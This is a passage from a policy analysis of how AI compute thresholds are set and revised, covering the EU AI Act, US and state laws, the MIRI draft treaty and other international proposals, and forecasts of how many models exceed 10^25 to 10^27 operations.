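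In early February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the note also moved work on the criteria for systemic risk to a list of lower priorities. Clearer criteria would make the exceptions described above easier to use. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months.

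Legislators could have changed the compute threshold themselves in the Digital Omnibus, but they did not. The Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to Article 51. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did amend Article 97, but only to add powers on other subjects, such as overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law. For the compute threshold, the five-year term, the right of revocation and the objection period did not change. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real", though she objects that the Act overregulates, particularly high-risk systems.

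### American practice

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order let the Commerce Department update its compute thresholds on its own. The order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Congress had no right to object to each change, so the department could in principle have moved faster than the Commission. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can create or remove such a power in a day. Revoking the order also removed its thresholds, whereas revoking the Commission's power would leave the existing threshold in the EU's Act.

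California's legislature first passed a bill closer to the European approach. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have had a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, but only a new statute can change the threshold. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. A recommendation made at the start of 2027 therefore could not usually change the threshold before January 2028.

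Yearly recommendations still have some value because they make an agency examine the threshold even when no politician has asked for a change, and they give legislators a ready-made proposal. The Commission has no comparable duty to publish a yearly assessment of its threshold. Adding one would take little work and would show whether the Commission had deliberately kept the threshold unchanged or had not reviewed it.

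New York shows that a legislature can revise its own definition fairly quickly when it wants to. As first passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Before the law took effect, lawmakers replaced that definition with California's but kept the figure of 10^26. That figure is part of the statutory definition, as it is in Illinois, so by default the legislature would have to change it.

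### Delay, lobbying and a small staff

The European record supports the objection that regulators are slow, though the procedure is not mainly to blame. The Act entered into force 28 months before December 2026, long enough to complete at least two changes even at the slow rate in the table, but the Commission has not formally begun one. The threshold dates from the political agreement of December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it has fallen by a factor of 27 since then. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said this autumn that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments.

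Defenders of discretion can reply that waiting may be sound. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall, and a formula adopted in 2023 would have committed the EU to one direction before that debate. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model while it considers the general threshold. The reply would be stronger if the Commission had published its reasons for waiting. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is waiting deliberately or just failing to act, and a formula would at least protect against a failure to act.

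Lobbying has been open and has mostly sought a higher threshold. One 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argues that 10^25 covers less capable models than the legislators intended. The lobbyists are self-interested, but Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission's own research service, recommended the same figure. The lobbying has not succeeded so far, even though France and Germany support a higher threshold.

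The objection period offers some protection against a captured regulator, since either Parliament or the Council can block a bad number. But neither can use its veto to force an update, so a company that benefits from the current threshold needs only to keep the Commission undecided. Vague concepts make that easier, because when nobody can say exactly what the threshold should identify, almost any number is defensible, including the existing one. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

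Staffing is the most practical objection. Stan reported in July 2026 that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, and Uuk cites a figure of about 40 for its AI safety unit in September. A few specialists can choose a threshold, with help from the scientific panel and outside researchers, but examining the models above it is more work. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026, and they say regulators should consider their own capacity when setting the threshold.

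Setting the threshold according to how many models staff can examine is sensible administration, but it gives an understaffed regulator a reason to prefer a high threshold regardless of the risk. Once a model is classified, its provider takes on legal duties even if no official ever examines the model. The Commission could therefore set the threshold according to which models' providers should have those duties, and decide separately which models its staff should examine first.

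## The case for renegotiation between states

A company that dislikes the Commission's threshold must obey it or leave the European market. No official has comparable power over the United States or China. If two rival states agree to limit training compute, either can break the agreement or withdraw from it, so a new limit lasts only if both accept it.

Every new limit shifts power between states. Suppose two states accept a ceiling of 10^25 operations for any training run. One has far more chips, and the other has researchers who get more out of each operation. Lowering the ceiling to 10^24 would leave the chip-rich state with less use for its chips and increase the advantage its rival gets from better methods. Raising it to 10^26 would help the chip-rich state if its rival could not assemble enough chips for so large a run. Neither government is likely to let a formula or an official it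 cannot overrule set the new limit.

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on a proposed chip technology, discusses caps on training compute as one way for states to preserve the balance of power. A cap would stop a state from pulling ahead by training with more compute. The balance could still shift, because a state with more chips could use them to run AI systems that look for better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie also expect states to find it hard to agree on which balance to preserve, since the leader would be giving up a large advantage.

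They offer a simple model of when a state would keep to such an agreement. The value of staying in is set at 1, and the value of losing an AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state has no reason to defect as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning an unrestricted race, d is the probability that such a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the probability that whoever defects first goes on to win. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, values that Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74.

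The model also shows why consent matters when a limit changes. If p = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.81, so the state stays. If the other members then impose a threshold that cuts the value of staying from 1 to 0.8, the state does slightly better by leaving. A single update can therefore make an agreement fail, even if it suited everyone when they signed it.

Renegotiation also lets states trade concessions, which a formula does not allow. A state asked to accept a lower ceiling could demand access to its rival's best model or more inspections of its rival's data centres. Aarne and Petrie think a veto over others' AI development would give lagging states this kind of leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

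### Limits on chips that no device controls

Aarne and Petrie describe the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-protected addition to AI chips that checks or enforces rules which states could update after the chips are sold. New rules would not reach chips without the device, so an agreement would also need to limit how powerful each of those chips may be and how many of them anyone may connect in a cluster. These limits on computing speed would also restrict training, because a slower cluster takes longer to perform a given number of operations.

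Aarne and Petrie argue that states would have to renegotiate these limits continuously. A country able to make its own chips could start producing unprotected ones that exceed the agreed performance, and no device could stop it. A new limit, like the original, would therefore work only if the chip-making states accepted it. States could sometimes negotiate through a looser institution instead of a formal conference.

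An international body would follow the state of the art and could call for tighter limits if oversight of unprotected clusters worked less well than states had hoped, or if the AI systems that people could train or run on those clusters proved more capable or more dangerous than expected. States could allow larger clusters if oversight worked very well, or if particular capabilities turned out to be less dangerous, perhaps because of new safeguards. An index of algorithmic progress would reflect only some of these changes, since it doesn't measure how well oversight is working.

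The argument is strongest for states that could leave and make their own chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Even a chip-making state would leave gradually, which would give the others time to react. A state without a chip industry would face the same limits but has little of this bargaining power.

### The MIRI draft agreement

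In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full draft treaty with specific thresholds and a procedure for changing them. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe, which they think could take decades. They set their limits low because they believe that building such AI with anything like present methods could cause human extinction.

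Under the draft, nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. A separate limit of 10^23 covers post-training, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could try to prevent large modifications.

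Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations, but runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. The developer's government would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to agree in writing. Owners would also have to keep a cluster in a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

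Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. That is a third of the compute they give for DeepSeek-V3 and a fifth of the compute for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The buffer is thin because, if algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. The draft agreement therefore needs a way either to lower the limit or to slow algorithmic progress, and it contains both.

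### Who could change the numbers

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China. It would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term to head the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would handle monitoring and technical rules. Article IV lets the Technical Body modify the training thresholds by the procedure in Article III. Article XIII lets its staff test models trained within the limits, which would show how much capability a given amount of compute now yields.

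If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can veto approval. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by less than a tenth in thirty days, so this procedure could easily keep pace with steady progress. It is also much faster than an EU delegated act, which would take six to twelve months.

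The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Article III has the Technical Body propose them, which suggests that the Council must then adopt them by consensus. Article XIV lets the Technical Body make the changes itself, subject to a veto. If the Council did nothing, the threshold would stay the same under this reading of Article III but change under Article XIV. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue a temporary change after it lapsed, which might make a thirty-day power permanent.

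The United States or China could veto a threshold it disliked, although neither could dismiss the Director-General on its own. Other members would have much weaker options. They could recommend an amendment, which the Council could ignore, or raise the matter at a review conference held every three years. If algorithms improve 3× a year, they would improve 27-fold between conferences.

A member could also withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

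For states outside the Council, this is closer to regulation by two foreign governments than to renegotiation. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council makes the agreement easier to adapt because fewer parties must agree, and they expect that other powerful states may join it. Their argument is reasonable about speed, but it also implies that the consent of most signatories would count for little once they had signed.

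### Restricting research instead of chasing the number

A fixed compute threshold continues to correspond to the same level of capability if algorithms stop improving. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on training across scattered computers, manufacturing AI chips, and designing more efficient ones. Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

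Scher and colleagues' main reason is the steady fall in the compute that a capability requires. If that compute falls to a third each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues would consider wrong in any case. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. A method other than deep learning might need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch it.

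Restrictions could help even if they only partly worked. If they slowed algorithmic progress from 3× to 1.2× a year, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a capability would take more than twelve years instead of about two, and states would need to renegotiate far less often.

Restricting research has large drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". People would give up the benefits of better general-purpose AI. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, so the rules would apply to universities as well as companies. The rules might also conflict with free speech in the United States. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested whether the Constitution allows this. A government could also abuse the power to track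 researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

Verifying a research ban is harder than verifying limits on chips, because a new training method can exist in a few people's heads. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Inspectors would also check that every training run above 10^22 FLOP used only techniques on an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest somebody had done banned research.

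Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A small group using ordinary computers to work on an alternative to deep learning could be very hard to find.

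*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later analysis from MIRI, adds that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate. Governments might also bar inspectors from classified AI programmes, and even a state with no such programme would then struggle to prove it. Barnett still thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. But tracking people would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, and companies are racing to automate it. States that want to rely on research restrictions therefore have a strong reason to adopt them before that happens.

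### The thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four specify a limit on training compute: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The paper compares the size of the thresholds but not the procedures for changing them.

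| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | How the numbers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | A technical body changes them, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None listed | An expert panel meets regularly and uses capability tests |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Outside Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison |
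| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Outside Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison |

The highest of the four proposed ban thresholds is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to more than six years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. All four proposals are meant to prevent dangerous training, so governments that disagree about the danger would probably start negotiations even further apart.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, and they cite the EU's delegated acts as a model. Their proposed expert panel would adjust the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Because such tests are imprecise, they recommend a substantial safety margin. The proposal resembles an efficiency-linked formula, but with experts judging the result. They describe no veto for states. Leaving one out would make updates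 faster but might make a rival power less willing to join.

### When the threshold becomes too low to enforce

Barnett points out that algorithmic progress forces states to lower a ban's threshold and also allows people to train a catastrophically dangerous model on smaller clusters, including those that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor were eventually enough to train such a model.

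The MIRI draft's assumptions about chips give a rough idea of how soon a single chip could train a dangerous capability. If the capability initially required 10^24 operations, one H100 would need about 32 years to train it. To cut that to one year, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 32. This would take a little over three years if the requirement fell 3× a year and about ten months if it fell 60× a year, the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett cites. If the capability initially required 10^27 operations, the times would be about nine and a half years and two and a half years. These figures are probably too short because they ignore whether the model would fit in one chip's memory. A consumer processor would not take much longer than an H100, however, since Aarne and Petrie note that the best gaming chips are not far behind those in data centres.

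Enforcement would become difficult well before that point. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner deliberately conceals a site, investigators cannot rule out its existence even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

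Under the draft's assumptions, the 100 chips in that container could perform 10^24 operations in about four months. The draft's main ban therefore already depends on finding clusters far smaller than satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues would also use sales records, compulsory declarations, inspections and whistleblowers, but they expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them, so the main weakness is the chips people already own.

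Negotiators could agree on a lower threshold that nobody could enforce. A formula or a regulator would face the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer either to negotiation. But this problem makes delay more harmful, because a threshold that inspectors could enforce this year may be too high to matter by the time states agree to lower it.

### Deadlock and holdouts

Under the MIRI draft, if the Director-General lowers a threshold and the Council does not approve the change within thirty days, the old threshold returns. This favours any state that wants a looser limit, because it only has to withhold its consent. If the Council argues for two years while algorithms improve 3× a year, the effective compute permitted under the old threshold grows ninefold.

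Aarne and Petrie consider a different default, in which the rules inside flexHEG chips would expire after a period such as three months and a chip without current rules would stop working. States would then have to keep negotiating, but any state with a veto could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips shut down. A state that had secretly learned to bypass its own devices would have even more to gain if negotiations failed.

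To prevent this, they suggest letting a majority of the approving states extend the current rules. That does not help if only the United States and China have a vote, because a majority would then require both. Letting either state extend the rules alone would keep the chips running, but a state that had agreed to a stricter rule could then secretly extend the old one in some of its own data centres. The chips could instead fall back on permanent, more restrictive rules that still allow small computations, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be technically very hard to build into early versions.

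States could instead agree in advance that the threshold will fall by a set factor each year unless they jointly decide otherwise. Stalling would then no longer loosen the limit, but it would benefit a state that welcomed the lower threshold, perhaps because it had better algorithms and fewer chips. No default is neutral between rivals, so states would have to negotiate the default as carefully as the threshold itself.

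Adding more states with vetoes would slow agreement and let the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules could become. Supermajority voting would avoid this, but Aarne and Petrie warn that other states could then combine against one, for example by restricting a type of chip that it mainly uses, so they expect major powers to insist on vetoes.

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to account for other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next-closest AI developer would probably catch up with the two powers in a couple of years. They propose denying AI chips to states that stay outside the agreement, and using sanctions and, as a last resort, force against any that try to build superintelligence. Barnett thinks governments could manage a small number of holdouts through such pressure, but not if the holdouts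 had acquired enough untracked chips for a large training run. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, more states will have enough chips to do it, so the two powers will need to persuade more governments to accept a lower threshold if they delay agreeing on one.

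## Should the threshold fall, rise or stay where it is?

People who favour formulas, regulators' decisions or treaties often disagree about which way the threshold should move because they want it to do different things. Some want it to mark a fixed level of danger, as in the MIRI treaty. Others want it to identify the leading models of the day, or to keep the number of regulated developers small enough for officials to handle. One number can serve all these aims in the year a law passes, but the aims later require different changes.

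### The direction each aim implies

If a model's danger depends only on what it can do, a threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. At the rate used so far, that means falling to a third of its value each year. A threshold that marks the leading models has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew 4 to 5× a year up to 2024. A regulator that wants a manageable caseload also has to raise its threshold while the number of large models keeps growing, though it could lower it again after hiring more staff.

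The EU's AI Act seems to be aimed at the leading models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a group whose membership changes over time. They argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models of a particular year, the Act would have named a date for legal certainty. On this reading, the Commission should move the threshold with the frontier, which would so far have meant raising it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes a similar assumption when criticising the EU threshold for staying fixed while the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. That growth would be no reason to change a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger.

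The Act's own grounds for an update are less clear, because they include increased hardware efficiency, which makes a training run cheaper without changing the model it produces. Heim and Koessler suspect that its inclusion reflects a misunderstanding.

Leaving the number alone does not preserve the threshold's original purpose either. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold of 10^25 covered models at the frontier and the American threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. If that is right, 10^25 is now about a hundredth of the largest runs. The EU threshold is now below the frontier, although the EU did not decide to be more cautious. Heim and Koessler described a threshold below the frontier as a very cautious choice, with a large margin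 of safety and the greatest chance of covering harmless models.

### Heim and Koessler's dilemma

Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms give regulators reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Lowering it keeps the law applying to models of the same capability. But better algorithms also let more developers reach that capability, including start-ups and academic groups with little money for compliance, and each additional developer adds to the regulator's work. Raising the threshold would spare these smaller developers, but it would also leave capable models outside the law.

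Suppose, as before, that 10^26 operations cost $300 million. A threshold of 10^25 then covers developers who can spend $30 million on a run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to mark the same capability. A run of that size would cost about $3.3 million even without cheaper chips, and many more organisations can spend that much than can spend $30 million.

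The argument for raising the threshold is weaker than the argument against lowering it. The law counts raw operations, so a better algorithm does not by itself push anyone over a fixed threshold. More developers cross it when computation gets cheaper or investors put in more money. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold to reduce the regulatory burden accepts more risk for society.

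They also doubt that a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as fast as algorithms improve, because a model's danger depends partly on the world around it. For example, software companies may use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, and institutions may get better at handling emergencies. A capability that was alarming at first could then become tolerable, and the threshold would not need to fall as far as the compute required to produce that capability.

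A simple extension of the efficiency-linked formula shows the effect. Let g be the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, and let a be the yearly factor by which the effective compute that society can safely tolerate grows. The threshold should then be

T(t) = T₀ × (a / g)^t

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3) and society does not adapt (a = 1), the threshold falls by a factor of 3 each year. If better defences let society tolerate twice as much effective compute each year (a = 2), it falls by a factor of 1.5. At a = 3 the threshold stays where it is, and above that it rises.

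Heim and Koessler's upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall therefore holds only while a is at least 1. They say that AI may help attackers more than defenders and that malicious actors may become more numerous. If those changes outweighed society's adaptation, a would be below 1 and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithms improve. A regulator shouldn't assume that the measured rate of algorithmic improvement is the fastest the threshold could need to fall.

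Heim and Koessler also expect precautionary thresholds to rise as knowledge improves, because there is less reason to keep covering models of a certain size once testers have examined them and found little risk.

### The case for raising 10^25 to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold tenfold. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also think a fixed level of capability will become steadily harder to track as algorithms improve. They add that training compute has been growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, although they consider the measurements very uncertain.

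They accept that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller models, but would deal with that mainly through other rules. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so could bring in many old models. This position is easier to defend because the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, though that helps mainly with well-known models.

Erben and colleagues' recommendation follows from the aim they chose. They leave open whether the EU should share that aim, and they list as a challenge for policymakers whether the threshold should give early notice of what is coming or cover every model with a particular level of capability. A government that chose full coverage could accept all their evidence about growing numbers and still reject 10^26.

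A list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives some idea of what the change would have meant in mid-2025. It contains 33 publicly disclosed models that Epoch AI believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Another eight had no numerical estimate. Taking the estimates at face value, a threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered between two and ten of the 33, and would have left out OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. That would have been a drastic cut in 2025, but by the end of 2026 the same threshold may cover more models than Erben and colleagues wanted.

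### How many models the thresholds cover

Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, is the most useful guide to those numbers. Their median growth rate of 4.1× a year combines two estimates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate, more detailed analysis projected that all AI computation would grow 3.4× a year. Kumar and Manning gave the slower estimate three times the weight. They also assumed that training released models would take 40% of all AI computation in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

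The forecasts extend a past pattern in which the largest models used most of the training compute. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 90% of the total. The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

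| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | Released that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

To keep the running total of models above the threshold at about 25, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years, or about 3.2× a year. The median estimates are 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold meant to keep marking the same level of capability would instead have to fall ninefold every two years. After two years, the thresholds under the two policies would differ by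 a factor of 90.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore help the EU only temporarily. The median total is slightly above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want at the end of 2026, and more than twice their target a year later. A threshold relative to the largest run avoids repeated changes and covers about 15 new models a year, although the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar medians by another method. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, and projected the number of models separately. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used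 separate data. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 models, if investment is lower than expected, to about 80, if it booms and spreads across more developers.

Both forecasts probably undercount smaller models, because the database includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations in 2025 but counted only 156 of them as notable. Nearly every model near the frontier counts as notable, so the undercount at 10^25 was small when the largest training runs were close to that size. It will grow as the frontier moves further above 10^25, so the figure of 165 for 2028 may well be too low.

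Erben and colleagues forecast a far wider range, from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 operations. The range covers three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 and the extremes of two fitted curves, so it overstates the uncertainty about any single date. The upper end is also hard to believe, because training 2,007 such models would take at least 2 × 10^28 operations. Kumar and Manning record 1.35 × 10^26 operations for 2023. If that total grew 4.1× a year, all notable models released from 2023 to the end of 2026 would together take about 1.2 × 10^28. Still, the forecast shows that a regulator can learn little from simply extrapolating the count from a few years of data.

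### Forecasts against the actual count

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. This is a limited test, since they had fitted the model to data from the same period. Later counts are more informative. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, about 30 by April 2025 and 33 by the middle of that year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45.

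No complete public count for 2026 appears to exist. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the following months. That fits the forecast, which implies about 32 new ones during the year, but it is too vague to confirm it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better check if it is complete.

Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch AI rated only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers disclosed too little to calculate compute directly, it often estimated compute from test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. The true total could therefore have been well above 33, or somewhat below it if some of the included models used less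 compute than estimated.

The number of models also overstates how many companies are involved, since the 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the forecast is right, a regulator that wants to examine each model has to plan for 77 by the end of 2026. To judge the burden on small firms, it should look at how many new companies cross the threshold, which neither forecast estimates.

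The EU's first enforcement steps give a rough idea of how many companies its officials deal with. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, according to a Chinese legal commentary (虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The Commission has not published the full list, and some recipients may have no model above 10^25. Stan reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, or about one for each recipient.

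### Dropping compute thresholds altogether

Like Sara Hooker, the American policy analyst Dean Ball doubted in 2024 that compute thresholds would last. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published that spring in Hyperdimensional, he argued that governments should stop using them to trigger the regulation of models. His main objection is that a compute threshold gives AI developers, who already want to spend less on computation, one more reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law imposes stricter rules on those that hold more capital.

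Ball thought a government could then either raise the threshold or hold it fixed, and that neither would work. If the threshold rose with the frontier, it would cover only the largest American companies, which already tested their models for safety, while smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities without being covered by the law. If it stayed at 10^26, falling costs would eventually bring much of the industry under oversight, even though there was little evidence at the time that advanced models were causing harm. He preferred to adapt existing laws and develop technical standards and better practices for safety testing.

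He did not discuss lowering the threshold. Lowering it would cover more of the smaller developers he said were escaping the law, but it would also add to the oversight he considered excessive. This is the dilemma Heim and Koessler describe. He was also willing to keep reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels. A government that took his advice would still need a number for those requirements and a way to update it, so his argument is about which duties should depend on compute.

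In autumn 2024, after California's governor had questioned the purpose of compute thresholds, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered the critics by defending them as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler had. Regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, on every model above the threshold, and would restrict a model only if the results justified it. Without a filter, they would have to demand the same expensive tests from every developer, including start-ups whose models could not plausibly be dangerous.

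This answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure. But the filter also has to catch the dangerous models, and the article's argument depends on new dangers appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. That is less likely to hold if developers gain more from compute used when a model runs, or from copying a larger model's abilities into a smaller one.

The article also supports raising the threshold only while regulators are looking for the first appearance of a dangerous capability. It suggests that if tests at one level find nothing, the regulator can raise the threshold and test the next generation. It explicitly leaves aside what should happen once such a capability has appeared and begins to spread to smaller models. Raising the threshold at that point would exempt models that regulators now had reason to worry about.

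### What evidence would settle the direction

For a threshold that marks a fixed level of danger, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the same tests every year. Officials could test models trained with different amounts of compute to find the least compute needed to, for instance, break into a standard set of computer systems. The yearly fall in that amount would give g for that skill. Repeating the test against systems with up-to-date defences would show how much of the danger remained, and so whether a was above or below 1. If models trained with little compute kept succeeding against current defences, the threshold should fall.

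If the threshold is meant to identify the leading models, regulators need verified figures for the largest training runs and need to know whether those runs still produce the most capable models. If they do, the threshold should rise as the largest runs grow. If models trained with a tenth of the compute regularly match the leaders, regulators should set the threshold at a smaller fraction of the largest run, which could mean lowering it for a time even while the largest run grows.

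The caseload is the easiest to measure. The Commission receives notifications from developers and knows how many hours its staff spend on each model. It could calculate how many models it can examine properly and set the threshold to produce that caseload. Such figures would justify examining fewer models but not show that the models left out were safe.

A ban on dangerous training and a duty to report may therefore need opposite adjustments. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and a country outside the treaty requires developers to report runs above the same figure so that it can learn about the newest models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the treaty's threshold must fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep banning the same capability. If the largest runs outside the treaty grow 4.5× a year, the reporting threshold must rise to about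 2 × 10^27 over the same period to keep covering only the leading developers.

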